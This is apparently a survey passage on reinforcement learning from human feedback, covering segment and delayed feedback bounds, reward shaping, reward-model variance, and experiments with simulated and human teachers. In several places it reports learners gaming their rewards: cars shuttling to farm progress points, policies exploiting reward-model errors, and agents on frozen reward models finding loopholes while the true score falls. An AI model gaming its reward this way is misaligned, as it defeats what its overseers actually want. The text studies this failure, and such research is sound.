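Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first few cuts. Going from five segments to ten requires 25% fewer trajectories but 50% more labels, and 20 segments require more of both than ten. The reward for a three-second segment is at most half a point, so even a perfect one gets a thumbs up only 62% of the time, and the randomness of 20 such labels adds up. By this formula, trajectories are fewest when m equals H·r_max, and labels are fewest at half that number. Someone who watches the whole drive anyway can press a button ten times with little extra effort, but a rater who has to stop and decide after every few sentences must make an effort for each label.

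Du and colleagues checked the pattern in a simulation with nine states, five actions and 100 steps per trajectory. Regret over 30,000 trajectories fell rapidly as the number of segments rose. The formula cannot hold literally when there are few segments. For one segment it gives a factor of about 70 billion, but each trajectory's total reward lay between −50 and 50, so total regret could not exceed 3 million. A factor that large means only that the learner might learn almost nothing from the labels in 30,000 trajectories.

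Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to cut the trajectory after seeing it. Equal segments gave the best bound, because a long segment on the flat part of the curve raises the bound far more than a short one lowers it. Cutting a 20-step drive into segments of 15 and 5 steps instead of 10 and 10 makes the slope-dependent part of their bound about 2.5 times as large. This compares upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that adaptive cuts never help. It also doesn't account for some segments, such as a complete lane change, being easier for a person to judge than others.

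### Why summed scores need fewer cuts

With summed scores, the number of segments barely affects regret. Du and colleagues' algorithm for this case has a regret upper bound of order SA√(HK), and their lower bound is √(SAHK). The number of segments appears only in a logarithm in the upper bound.

Suppose each of the drive's 20 steps adds noise with variance 1. A single total for the drive then has noise variance 20. Five segment totals have variance 4 each, which also adds up to 20. Regret depends on the total reward of the trajectory, and the segment scores don't estimate that total any better. In a simulation with three states, regret stayed almost the same for small m and fell slightly for large m.

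An algorithm can solve the credit assignment problem from one number per trajectory because each trajectory visits a different mix of states and actions, which lets the algorithm solve for the reward of each. A shopper could similarly work out the price of every item from enough receipts that show only totals. A simple policy gradient method does not solve for these individual rewards, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that it would learn equally well from totals.

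The result also depends on how a person's error changes with segment length. If the error were equally large for long and short segments, a single total would have a variance of 1 and the sum of five scores a variance of 5, so fewer scores would be better. If people lose track during long drives, their errors might grow faster than the model assumes, and shorter segments would help.

### One score for a whole trajectory

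So far the learner has needed to discover only the rewards. Usually it also has to learn how the world responds to its actions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, cover this harder case, with one summed score per trajectory. Their algorithm has a regret of about

$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}$$

once K is large. This is the same rate as the lower bound for a learner that sees the reward of every single step, when the effects of actions can vary from step to step. The two agree because learning the effects of actions is the expensive part. Learning the rewards from totals costs at least √(SAHK), but that is smaller by a factor of H, and in a long run it disappears behind the larger cost.

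The learner does need to see the states it visited and the actions it took. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) considers a learner that sees only the total reward. In this setting, as Liu and colleagues recount, regret that grows exponentially with H is unavoidable in the worst case.

The equality also fails if the rewards keep changing. *Near-Optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) lets an adversary choose new losses for every trajectory. If the learner sees only one total per trajectory but knows the effects of actions, the best possible rate is H²√(SAK). For a learner that sees the loss at each step, *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives an optimal rate of √(HSAK). The papers may count states differently,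 but either way the single total makes the rate at least H times larger, which is a factor of 20 for the drive.

With other kinds of feedback on whole trajectories, regret also grows with the square root of the number of trajectories, as it does with thumbs-up or thumbs-down labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) proves this for raters who grade each trajectory on a scale with several levels, again assuming that the effects of actions are known. The constant in front still rises exponentially with the range of reward values that the algorithm must allow for, and extra levels can speed up learning only by changing that constant. Mao, Fan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL*, prove square-root growth for preference labels too, even when the learner approximates values with a broad class of functions. The growth rate is therefore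 little help in choosing which signal to collect, because it leaves out constants, even when they differ as much as 148 and 2.7.

### Where the segment bounds stop applying

Du and colleagues' bounds treat every state and action separately, and their regret guarantee for thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback grows with the cube of the number of states times the cube of the number of actions. That product is already about 91,000 in their nine-state simulation. For a language model, the state is the text so far. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 500 tokens, so hardly any text recurs. Liu and colleagues solve this problem by using features, but the features must be supplied in advance and the rewards must be a weighted sum of them. Neural networks have to find their own features during training, which neither set of theorems covers.

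The exponential factor comes from a worst case. In the tasks used to prove the lower bound, every action earns close to the maximum, so almost every segment gets a thumbs up and the labels carry almost no information. Raters can avoid this by setting a higher standard for a thumbs up. If a rater gives one only to drives better than a typical drive worth 9.5 points, a 10-point drive has an effective score of 0.5, where the sigmoid's slope is 0.24. Comparisons have a similar effect automatically, because only the gap between two scores matters and two answers from the same policy usually have close scores. A single preference label on two whole answers may therefore be much less wasteful than the figure of 148 would imply, although the segment theorems don't cover comparisons.

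The theorems also assume that the rater follows the sigmoid exactly and that the algorithm knows r_max. A rater who presses the wrong button 10% of the time, however good the drive was, violates the first assumption. More labels average out such errors only if the algorithm accounts for them, as the reward model of Christiano and colleagues does.

### What late feedback costs

All these bounds assume that feedback arrives before the next trajectory starts. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) studied delayed feedback for a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options. They found that delay adds a term to regret in stochastic problems, where each option's average reward stays fixed. In their bound for adversarial problems, where rewards can change in any way, delay multiplies the regret.

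In the stochastic case, the order in which an option's rewards arrive doesn't matter. The learner can therefore store late rewards in a separate queue for each option and run an ordinary algorithm on them. When the algorithm selects an option, the learner gives it a reward from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the learner keeps picking the option until a reward arrives. The algorithm runs as it would without delay, so the delay adds loss only through the extra picks.

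For UCB1, a standard algorithm that picks the option with the highest optimistic estimate, Joulani and colleagues simply let it use whatever rewards have arrived. With two options whose average rewards differ by Δ, its regret after n choices is at most

$$\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta} + 3.5\,\Delta + \Delta\, G$$

where G is the expected value of the largest number of rewards from the worse option that are outstanding at once. Suppose people like one style of answer 75% of the time and another 25% of the time, so Δ = 0.5, and the system makes 10,000 choices. The first two terms come to 149. If each reward is seven choices late, the delay adds at most 3.5, or about 2%. If each reward is 5,000 choices late, it adds up to 2,500, which is 17 times the rest of the bound. In that case the system makes half of its choices before it hears anything at all.

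For adversarial problems, the 2013 method runs several copies of an algorithm, and each copy waits for its own feedback before it chooses again. With a constant delay of eight choices, nine copies each make n/9 of the n choices. If one copy's regret grows as the square root of its number of choices, the total grows as 9 × √(n/9) = 3√n, three times the regret without delay. Joulani and colleagues had no lower bound showing that this was optimal when the learner sees only the rewards of its own choices.

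Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, extended the additive result to whole trajectories. The queues no longer work, because the learner in their model also has to wait for the record of which states it visited. Their solution is to recompute the policy only when the data on some state and action have grown by a set fraction. For a mean delay of τ trajectories, this adds a term of about H²SAτ, while the main term for the best algorithms is about √(SAH³K). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two are equal when

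$$K = HSA\,\tau^2$$

With 20 steps, ten states and five actions, a feedback delay of one trajectory stops dominating after 1,000 trajectories, and a delay of 100 does so after 10 million. Human labels are usually an easier case, because the system has its own record of each trajectory immediately and only the label is late. Howson and colleagues expect a smaller delay term in that case, about HSAτ, and prove it for one algorithm. If it also holds for the best algorithms, a delay of 100 would stop dominating after about 25,000 trajectories.

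They also ran simulations on a chain of 30 states with a reward only at the far end. The extra regret rose linearly with the mean delay, as the theory predicts. Updating the policy as soon as any feedback arrived worked best, even though this method has a weaker theoretical guarantee, so a better bound does not reliably show which of two algorithms will learn faster.

In November 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues gave sharper bounds for adversarial problems with whole trajectories. Let D be the total delay, summed over all trajectories. Their algorithm's regret is of the order of H^(5/2)√(SAK) + H³√D, compared with a lower bound of H√(SAK) + H√D, so the two differ only in their powers of H. Delay also adds a term here, but this one doesn't shrink relative to the main term as K grows. If all feedback arrives τ trajectories late, D equals τK, so √D grows as fast as √K. In the lower bound, the delay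 term is then √(τ/SA) times the main term, however long the run. If SA is 50, the delay term is 14% of the main term for a delay of one trajectory and ten times the main term for a delay of 5,000.

The algorithm deliberately delays some feedback. It evaluates each policy partly with trajectories collected later, and keeps updating in the meantime. This delay adds no more regret than the estimation errors do.

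People's judgements probably fall between the stochastic and adversarial cases. A rater whose taste is stable is close to the stochastic case, where a long enough run makes up for the delay. If raters become stricter as the system improves, old labels no longer reflect what they want, and the adversarial bound is safer to use.

None of these theorems covers the problem that a teacher's reaction time causes in live driving. They assume that each piece of feedback comes with a time stamp identifying the choice it refers to, but a button press has no such stamp. The 2% in the example is only the loss from waiting. Crediting the wrong action can cause a far greater loss, as experiments with simulated teachers in mazes show. The bounds also leave out the staleness that builds up in language model training.

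### Dense rewards that keep the same goal

Developers often add dense rewards of their own to a sparse one, for example a bonus for each bit of progress toward a destination. This practice, called reward shaping, can change what the best policy is. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (1999) when it cannot. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state. When the system moves from state s to state s′, add the reward

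$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the learner multiplies the weight of a reward for each step it lies in the future. The theorem guarantees that adding the reward does not change which policies are best. Conversely, if an added reward does not have this form, there are tasks in which it makes a worse policy the best one.

The proof is short. With γ = 1, the added rewards along a trajectory are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the last potential minus the first. If the potential is zero at the end of every trajectory, the sum is −Φ(s₀). The system's actions cannot affect this value, so every policy's total reward changes by the same amount.

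Suppose a car starts five blocks from its destination and moves one block per step, for at most 60 steps. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 0.1 points per step. Driving straight there takes five steps and scores 9.5, while shuttling back and forth and arriving at step 59 scores 4.1. If the car also earns one point for every block it moves toward the destination, with no extra penalty for moving away, the direct drive scores 14.5. The shuttling car makes 32 forward moves and scores 36.1, so the best policy is now to shuttle for as long as possible before arriving.

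Using minus the distance as the potential fixes this. Moving forward still earns a point, but moving back loses one, and a car that runs out of time gets a final adjustment that brings its potential to zero. These rewards now add exactly five points to every drive. The direct drive scores 14.5 and the shuttling one 9.1, the same gap as before. A similar problem arises with written answers. Giving a point for each correct step in a solution rewards padding it with trivial steps, whereas rewarding changes in the estimated chance of success doesn't, provided the final adjustment is made properly.

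The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but not that the learner will find it quickly. A well-chosen potential can speed up learning a great deal. If Φ is the total future reward that the best policy would earn from each state, the immediate shaped reward is zero on average for the best action and negative on average for any worse action, so the learner no longer needs to look ahead. A misleading potential keeps the same best policy but can make it much harder to find. Training also usually stops before it reaches the best policy, and the theorem doesn't cover the policy the system has learned by then.

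The same condition applies to a human teacher's scores as to a developer's bonus. A teacher who praises every move toward the goal but ignores moves away from it gives the learner an incentive to go back and forth, as with the shuttling car. A teacher who consistently scores both progress and setbacks comes closer to potential-based shaping.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Two reward functions can agree on which answers are best, yet a learner may reach those answers much faster with one than with the other. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows this for reward models and policy gradient methods. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy matters alongside reward variance, which is how widely the model's scores spread over the answers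 the current policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy usually writes one of three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. This is the right order, so the reward model's accuracy on them is perfect. But a policy gradient method changes each answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. Here no score is more than 0.01 from the average, so the policy hardly changes. Theorists call such an objective flat because small changes to the policy barely affect the expected score.

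For a starting variance V, averaged over the training prompts, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

Shrinking all the gaps between scores tenfold reduces the variance a hundredfold, which makes this minimum time 4.6 times as long. The result applies to any source of rewards, including automatic verdicts. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, the variance of a right-or-wrong reward is 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, so the minimum time is about three times as long. A verdict also carries few bits of information when the success rate is this low.

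Training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof gives a high score to one good answer and scrambles the ranking of the rest. The policy improves quickly because it soon learns to write that answer. This proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. The theorems also assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

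The experiments relax both assumptions. Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a large reward model in place of human judgement. They built five smaller reward models from different mixes of labels, plus one that kept the large model's exact ranking but squeezed its scores together. The squeezed model ranked every pair correctly, but its variance was only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the other five. Those five ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. The policy improved significantly more slowly with the squeezed model. In the first couple of passes through the data, some of the imperfect models worked better than training directly on the large model's scores, which had a variance of 0.26.

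After one pass, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. The exact values mean little because they come from a handful of reward functions, one of them designed to be slow. Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall, because the policy learned to exploit their errors.

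Multiplying all scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold, but it would amplify the noise in the sampled gradients just as much, and in preliminary tests it didn't change the pattern. Collecting different labels helped more, and the reward model trained only on comparisons of the policy's own answers had twice the variance of the one trained only on comparisons of other models' answers (0.63 against 0.31). It also ranked the policy's answers more accurately.

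Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies. One reward model had the highest variance for every starting policy, and the scores it gave rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, and the answers did not improve as much as the scores.

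## Experiments with simulated teachers

Experiments can test real learning algorithms rather than the idealized learners that theorems describe, but it is hard to isolate the cause of slow learning with a human teacher. A tired teacher may respond less often, later and less accurately at the same time, and any of these could be the cause. Researchers therefore often replace the person with a program that computes feedback from the task's true reward. They can then delay, withhold or corrupt some of the feedback while keeping everything else the same.

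*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from preference labels, gives two more reasons for using simulated teachers. Researchers don't have access to a person's true reward function, so they can't measure exactly how well a system learned what a human teacher wanted. Human teachers are also too slow for experiments that compare many algorithms. For example, Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) trained 1,100 agents (learning systems that act in an environment) for *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. On the hardest task, each agent took more than two million steps. A person judging one step per second would need 23 days without a break to teach one such agent.

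### Late and missing feedback in a maze

*DQN-TAMER* tested late and missing feedback in two small games. In the first, an agent started five squares from the goal in an 8-by-8 maze. It earned one point for reaching the goal and lost 0.01 points per step. The simulated teacher gave +1 for a step that reduced the distance to the goal and −1 for any other step. In the second, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid had to pick up a passenger and then deliver them, so the right direction changed after the pickup. The paper tracked the reward per game during training, averaged over 30 runs with the extremes left out.

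The teacher responded to each step with a probability that was high in some runs and low in others. In the runs with delay, a response came immediately 30% of the time, one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. The average delay was only 0.8 steps, but 70% of responses arrived after the agent had moved again.

The baseline was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The simplest way to use a teacher is to add the feedback to the game's own reward, a naive form of reward shaping. A DQN trained this way did better than one without a teacher when feedback was immediate, but the advantage disappeared when feedback was delayed. If the agent steps toward the goal and then away from it, praise for the first step can arrive with the second. The algorithm then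 learns that moving away is good, and the delay bounds do not account for this loss.

The remedy in *DQN-TAMER* has two parts. The algorithm keeps the teacher's feedback out of Q and learns a separate function, H(s, a), which predicts how the teacher will respond to an action. It also spreads each signal over recent actions. When feedback f arrives, the algorithm adjusts H to reduce

$$\sum_{(s,a)\ \text{recent}} \big(H(s,a) - f\big)^2$$

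The recent actions here are the latest one and the two before it. Since no response was more than two steps late, the action that prompted it was always among the three. The other two also receive credit or blame, which may be wrong. But an action has different neighbors each time, so these errors partly cancel out, while the feedback on the action itself recurs.

To choose an action, the agent picks the one with the highest value of

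$$\alpha_q\,Q(s,a) + \alpha_h\,H(s,a)$$

Both weights start at 1, and the algorithm multiplies α_h by 0.9999 after every step, which halves it about every 6,900 steps. The teacher therefore guides early exploration, and the game's reward matters more later. This helped DQN-TAMER keep improving when the teacher left after 30 games, while Deep TAMER, an earlier algorithm that learns only from the teacher, stopped improving. Deep TAMER also did especially badly when feedback was rare. More frequent feedback led to faster learning and higher final rewards. *DQN-TAMER* presents these results as learning curves and doesn't quantify the time saved.

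The delays spanned fewer actions than in live driving, where a person's reaction can come six or seven actions late. In driving, the algorithm would have to spread each signal over more actions, most of which the person wasn't reacting to. But a car's steering changes little from one tenth of a second to the next, so crediting a neighboring action does less harm than in a maze, where the next step may go the opposite way.

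The researchers also built a small robot car that learned to navigate a physical maze from a person's facial expressions. The software misclassified good expressions as bad, or bad ones as good, about 15% of the time, but the car still learned. This was a demonstration with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much the errors slowed learning.

### How often to correct a robot arm

More feedback helped in the maze, but Harnack and colleagues found that it can also slow learning. Their agents controlled a simulated robot arm that had to reach targets anywhere within its range. They tested the arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, with two or four joints, and a KUKA industrial arm with two, four or seven. At each step, the teacher checked the latest movement with a fixed probability. If the hand had moved farther from the target, the teacher undid the movement and the agent tried another.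 These corrections did not change the agent's reward, which was one point for reaching the target and nothing otherwise.

The researchers compared eleven probabilities from 0 to 0.99 on each of the five tasks, with 20 agents at each probability. They measured the failure rate, the percentage of test targets that an agent missed with no teacher present. To compare speeds, they found how many steps the fastest group took to reach a given failure rate, then compared all groups at that number of steps.

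The table shows the failure rate of agents with a teacher minus that of agents without one, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean the teacher helped. "Early" is the point when the fastest group's failure rate reached 5% (NAO, two joints), 25% (NAO, four), 40% (KUKA, two) or 50% (KUKA, four and seven). "Best" compares the lowest failure rates reached at any time in training.

| Task | Early, half of steps checked | Early, 99% checked | Best, half of steps checked | Best, 99% checked |
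|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAO, 2 joints | −9.9 | −6.2 | −4.0 | −4.2 |
| NAO, 4 joints | −36.9 | −40.4 | no clear effect | +3.2 |
| KUKA, 2 joints | no clear effect | +7.4 | −4.3 | −3.7 |
| KUKA, 4 joints | −25.8 | +22.7 | no clear effect | +2.1 |
| KUKA, 7 joints | −28.2 | +21.4 | −6.9 | −1.8 |

Checking half of the steps sped up early learning in four of the five tasks, but checking nearly all of them slowed the KUKA arm early on. The largest effect came later in training, in the seven-joint task. When the fastest group missed only 10% of targets, agents with near-constant correction missed 81 percentage points more than agents with no teacher, though they eventually caught up and finished slightly ahead. For the four-joint NAO arm, near-constant correction gave the largest early gain but the worst final result.

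The best frequency therefore depends on both the task and the learner's current skill, which explains why earlier studies disagreed. Some recommended as much feedback as possible, some recommended a moderate amount, and others judged that frequent feedback brought too little gain to justify the effort. Harnack and colleagues reproduced each of these patterns in some task at some stage of training. Many of the earlier studies used small grid worlds and reported only total reward, which hides differences between early and late learning.

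Too much correction probably hurts because it makes training too easy. A teacher who undoes every mistake keeps the agent away from the positions that follow mistakes, which the agent must handle alone in the test. To measure how much easier the teacher made the task, the researchers compared the failure rates of untrained agents with and without the teacher's help. The best correction frequencies early in training reduced the failure rate to between 78% and 95% of its level without help, and frequencies that reduced it much further tended to slow learning. A developer can run this check before training starts, although the range comes from only five tasks.

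Changing the feedback frequency during training can combine the advantages of different frequencies. In the two-joint KUKA task, some agents started with no feedback, switched to 50% after 14 rounds of training, and switched to 99% after 18. They learned quickly at first and also reached the low failure rate of near-constant correction. But this was one task, and the researchers already knew how the fixed frequencies had performed on it.

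The comparison also changes if speed means improvement per unit of the teacher's effort. In the seven-joint task, checking 20% of steps gave the largest early gain, 32 points, but checking 10% gave 25 points with half as many checks per step. In the four-joint KUKA task, however, checking 10% gave less than a quarter of the gain at 60%, so infrequent feedback doesn't always achieve most of the gain.

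Timing mattered less for preference labels. Lee and colleagues kept the total number of labels fixed and collected more of them early, more late, or the same number in each session. Over ten runs per condition, no schedule had a large advantage in most tasks. This may be because a reward model trained on old labels continues to score new behavior, whereas undoing a movement affects only what the agent does next.

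### Wrong corrections and wrong labels

In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) tested the effect of noise on a simulated model racecar that drove through houses. At each step, the car chose among 64 possible one-meter paths. The simulated teacher had a hidden cost for every path, such as a high cost for passing close to a door. Whenever the cost of the car's choice was at least one unit above the lowest available, the teacher corrected the car by specifying the path the teacher wanted.

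The researchers added random Gaussian noise to the costs, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and ran ten trials at each level. The noise affected both which path the teacher recommended and when it stepped in. More noise slowed learning, leaving costs higher after 5,000 steps even though the teacher had made more corrections. At a standard deviation of 1, as large as the gap that triggered a correction, the car's route still looked good. At 2, the car followed its path but ignored the doors.

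Schmittle and colleagues also proved a regret bound for corrections that are imperfect but still useful. Suppose that following a correction always gains at least a fraction α of what the best action would gain. Regret over T steps is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{T}$$

If each correction achieves only half the possible improvement, the bound doubles, and the learner may need four times as many steps to reach the same average loss. Gaussian noise sometimes produces corrections that make things worse, and the guarantee doesn't cover these.

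In a separate test without noise, the car learned from three kinds of feedback in three houses, again with ten trials each. The three kinds were naming the right path, comparing the car's choice with a random path, and giving a rough instruction such as "avoid doors". Naming the right path took the fewest corrections in every house. This fits the fact that a choice among 64 paths can carry six bits of information, while a comparison of two paths can carry only one. Neither of the other two kinds was consistently better than the other.

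The teacher's tolerance for deviations also affected learning. A teacher that corrected every deviation produced the best driving but intervened most often. When the threshold for intervening was one unit, learning stalled in two of the three houses because the teacher stopped correcting the car while it was still driving too close to stairs or chairs. Records of takeovers in real cars similarly miss poor driving that the human tolerates.

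Noise in preference labels usually means that the teacher picks the wrong option. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, flipped labels at random while simulated bodies learned to move, with five runs per setting. A two-legged walker's average score fell from 848 with 10% of labels wrong to 633 at 20%, 363 at 30% and 120 at 40%. A running body called HalfCheetah lost less, falling from 652 at 10% to 309 at 40%. Over this range, the most information a label can carry falls from 0.53 bits to 0.03, so learning declined less than the information count alone would suggest. The algorithm, RIME, helped by discarding or reversing labels that strongly contradict its reward model.

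Lee and colleagues tested simulated teachers that could pick the wrong clip 10% of the time, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which both clips were poor, or call similar clips equal. Across two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, wrong labels often led to poor results. Skipping pairs and declaring ties did little harm, and in the harder walking task, teachers that did so worked better than a perfect teacher that always had to choose. It may therefore be better to let raters decline a comparison than to make them guess. Training the reward model to expect random responses 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues had done, helped only marginally.

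### Six kinds of feedback compared

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, made the broadest comparison. They used ten simulated environments: six bodies that learn to move, a robot arm, and three driving tasks (merging, highway driving and a roundabout). For each environment they generated six kinds of feedback:

- a rating from 1 to 10 for a segment of up to 50 steps
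- a comparison of two segments
- a demonstration of good behavior
- a correction, which is a better version of a given segment
- a description, which gives a score to a group of similar situations and actions
- a comparison of two such groups

Each kind of feedback had about 10,000 items. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind and then trained a policy on that model's scores. They measured the true reward per trajectory during training and averaged it over five runs.

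When the feedback was perfect, several types worked about as well as comparisons or better. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, although demonstrations did best with a simulated swimmer. Descriptions may have an advantage because they are denser. Each description scores one kind of moment directly, while a rating covers up to 50 steps, so the reward model has to infer which of them mattered.

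Metz and colleagues also added noise to the true rewards before generating the feedback, and ran three repetitions with each of the six moving bodies. Noise affected descriptions least, and hurt them seriously only with the swimmer. It weakened the match between learned and true rewards more for ratings and comparisons. Rewards learned from demonstrations matched the true rewards less closely to begin with, but noise also weakened that match less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final policy, particularly with corrections, perhaps because it stopped the reward model from fitting tiny differences between similar segments. The noise tests didn't include driving.

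With fewer items, the ranking changed, and comparisons did relatively well while ratings and descriptions lost more. This test put descriptions at a disadvantage, because the researchers formed the groups from the full data and then discarded some, instead of forming fewer, broader groups. Descriptions are also the hardest kind of feedback to collect from people. A program can sort millions of moments into 10,000 groups and score each group, but a person would need some way to see what the moments in a group have in common.

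Combining all six kinds of feedback gave mixed results. Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models' scores, in one version giving less weight to models that were uncertain. With HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single kind. With a two-legged walker, it did no better than the average single kind and sometimes worse. In smaller experiments on an earlier version of HalfCheetah, with four runs each, corrections were the weakest kind. Every pair that left them out beat both of its members, while combinations that included them did worse. This suggests that adding another kind of feedback helps only if its reward model is good enough not to drag down the average.

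### What simulated teachers leave out

Random label flips are equally likely on obvious and close pairs, but people make most of their mistakes on close ones. *PEARL* (2026), which presents a system for training language-model tutors, gives an indication of the difference. It compares its reward model with the judgements of two experienced teachers on 300 pairs of tutoring dialogues. The model and the teachers agreed on 94.3% of the clearest pairs but only 69.3% of the closest.

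Li, Kethireddy and Das tested the effect of errors that cluster in this way. In one condition, they flipped the labels of the pairs that the reward model scored most nearly equal. With 30% of labels wrong, the learner scored 182 on HalfCheetah, compared with 473 when the errors were random. RIME looks for labels that contradict a confident prediction, so errors on close pairs are hard for it to detect. On the walker task, however, the learner scored higher with clustered errors than with random ones (498 against 363). At a 10% error rate, learners scored lower with structured errors than with random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons covering several error patterns, although scores varied widely between runs.

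Clustered errors can also be nearly harmless. In the same study, a small vision-language model teaching a pole-balancing task got 46% of comparisons wrong, mostly between images that looked almost the same. The learner scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Confusing two nearly identical positions does little harm because their true rewards are nearly identical too. Larger models made far fewer errors, and learners trained on their labels did slightly worse than those trained with the same share of random errors, but those results come from single runs. The label error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how much learning will suffer.

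Most simulated teachers also keep the same standards throughout training. Lee and colleagues partly departed from this by raising the thresholds for skipping a pair of clips or declaring a tie as the learner's average score rose. But the rule for judging which clip was better never changed, so these experiments don't show what happens when raters become stricter as the system improves.

The simulations also leave out fatigue. The teacher in *DQN-TAMER* could leave after 30 games, but its feedback did not get worse before then. A tired person may slow down and make more mistakes before stopping. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), participants without an algorithm's help made no fewer edits toward the end of a 30-minute session, but labeling contracts can last for weeks.

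Language models can imitate people more flexibly than a fixed formula can, but they also introduce distortions. The same writing study found that methods for inferring a user's style helped simulated users but not real people, partly because the simulated users had exaggerated preferences that were easy to infer. *TellOnce* (2026) compared a simulated user of coding agents with records from five AI researchers. In the 357 cases where a researcher had corrected the agent, the simulated user identified the preference behind the correction about two-thirds of the time.

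## Studies with human teachers

A simulated teacher judges behavior by the same formula that researchers use to measure the learner's progress, while a person has only a description of the task and a sense of what looks right. Several studies trained the same learner once on feedback from people and once on feedback from a simulated teacher to find out how much this difference matters.

### Human and synthetic comparisons

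In 2017, Christiano and colleagues used human and synthetic labels to train learners on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. People, mostly contractors, read a description of one or two sentences and then compared pairs of short clips, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. A program produced the synthetic labels by picking whichever clip had earned the higher true reward. The human work took between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and people judged less than 1% of the learner's behavior.

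On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. In most of the games, they worked as well as synthetic labels or slightly worse, and 5,500 human labels often led to about the same performance as 3,300 synthetic ones. The study suggests several causes for the difference: labeling errors, inconsistency between contractors who worked on the same run, and an uneven pace of work, which concentrated the labels in a few stretches of training. In Q\*bert, the learner never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences are weak evidence.

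Feedback from people clearly worked better than feedback from the program on two tasks, Ant and Enduro. In Ant, which involves a simulated robot, the raters had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this turned out to be a useful intermediate goal. In Enduro, a racing game, the player has to pass other cars. A beginner that steers at random hardly ever passes one, so it can learn almost nothing from the game's score or from a program that compares scores. The human raters tended to reward any progress toward passing a car, so the learner received useful feedback before it could score.

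This advantage depended on the learner. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a DQN instead of the earlier study's policy gradient method. With synthetic labels, the DQN scored between 1,400 and 1,600 on Enduro, where the earlier learner had scored zero. Partial credit from people therefore seems to help most when the learner explores poorly on its own.

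Human feedback can also do harm. Across nine games, Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels beat synthetic ones only in Beamrider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The annotator preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Instead of exploring further, the agent got stuck repeating the moves that had earned approval, like the car that shuttled back and forth to collect progress points. In Montezuma's Revenge, the annotator also penalized deaths, which don't lower the game's score.

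Labels also need to keep arriving during training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the synthetic labels at the start, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on frozen reward models from successful runs. In three of the nine games, the new agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score fell. When labels arrive throughout training, a teacher can rate such behavior poorly soon after it appears.

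### When synthetic labels predict human results

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) examined how the gap between human and synthetic labellers changes during training. The learner controlled a simulated two-legged body that had to stand, walk or run. It received 1,000 labels in ten rounds, the last at step 190,000, then trained without new labels until step 500,000. Fifty people judged each pair of clips, and the majority choice became the label.

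The table gives the learner's reward as a fraction of what an identical learner earned when it trained on the true reward. The figures are averages over ten repetitions. In the first round, people and the program labeled the same clips.

| Task | After one round: people | After one round: program | Steps 0–190,000: people | Steps 0–190,000: program | Steps 190,000–500,000: people | Steps 190,000–500,000: program |
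|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
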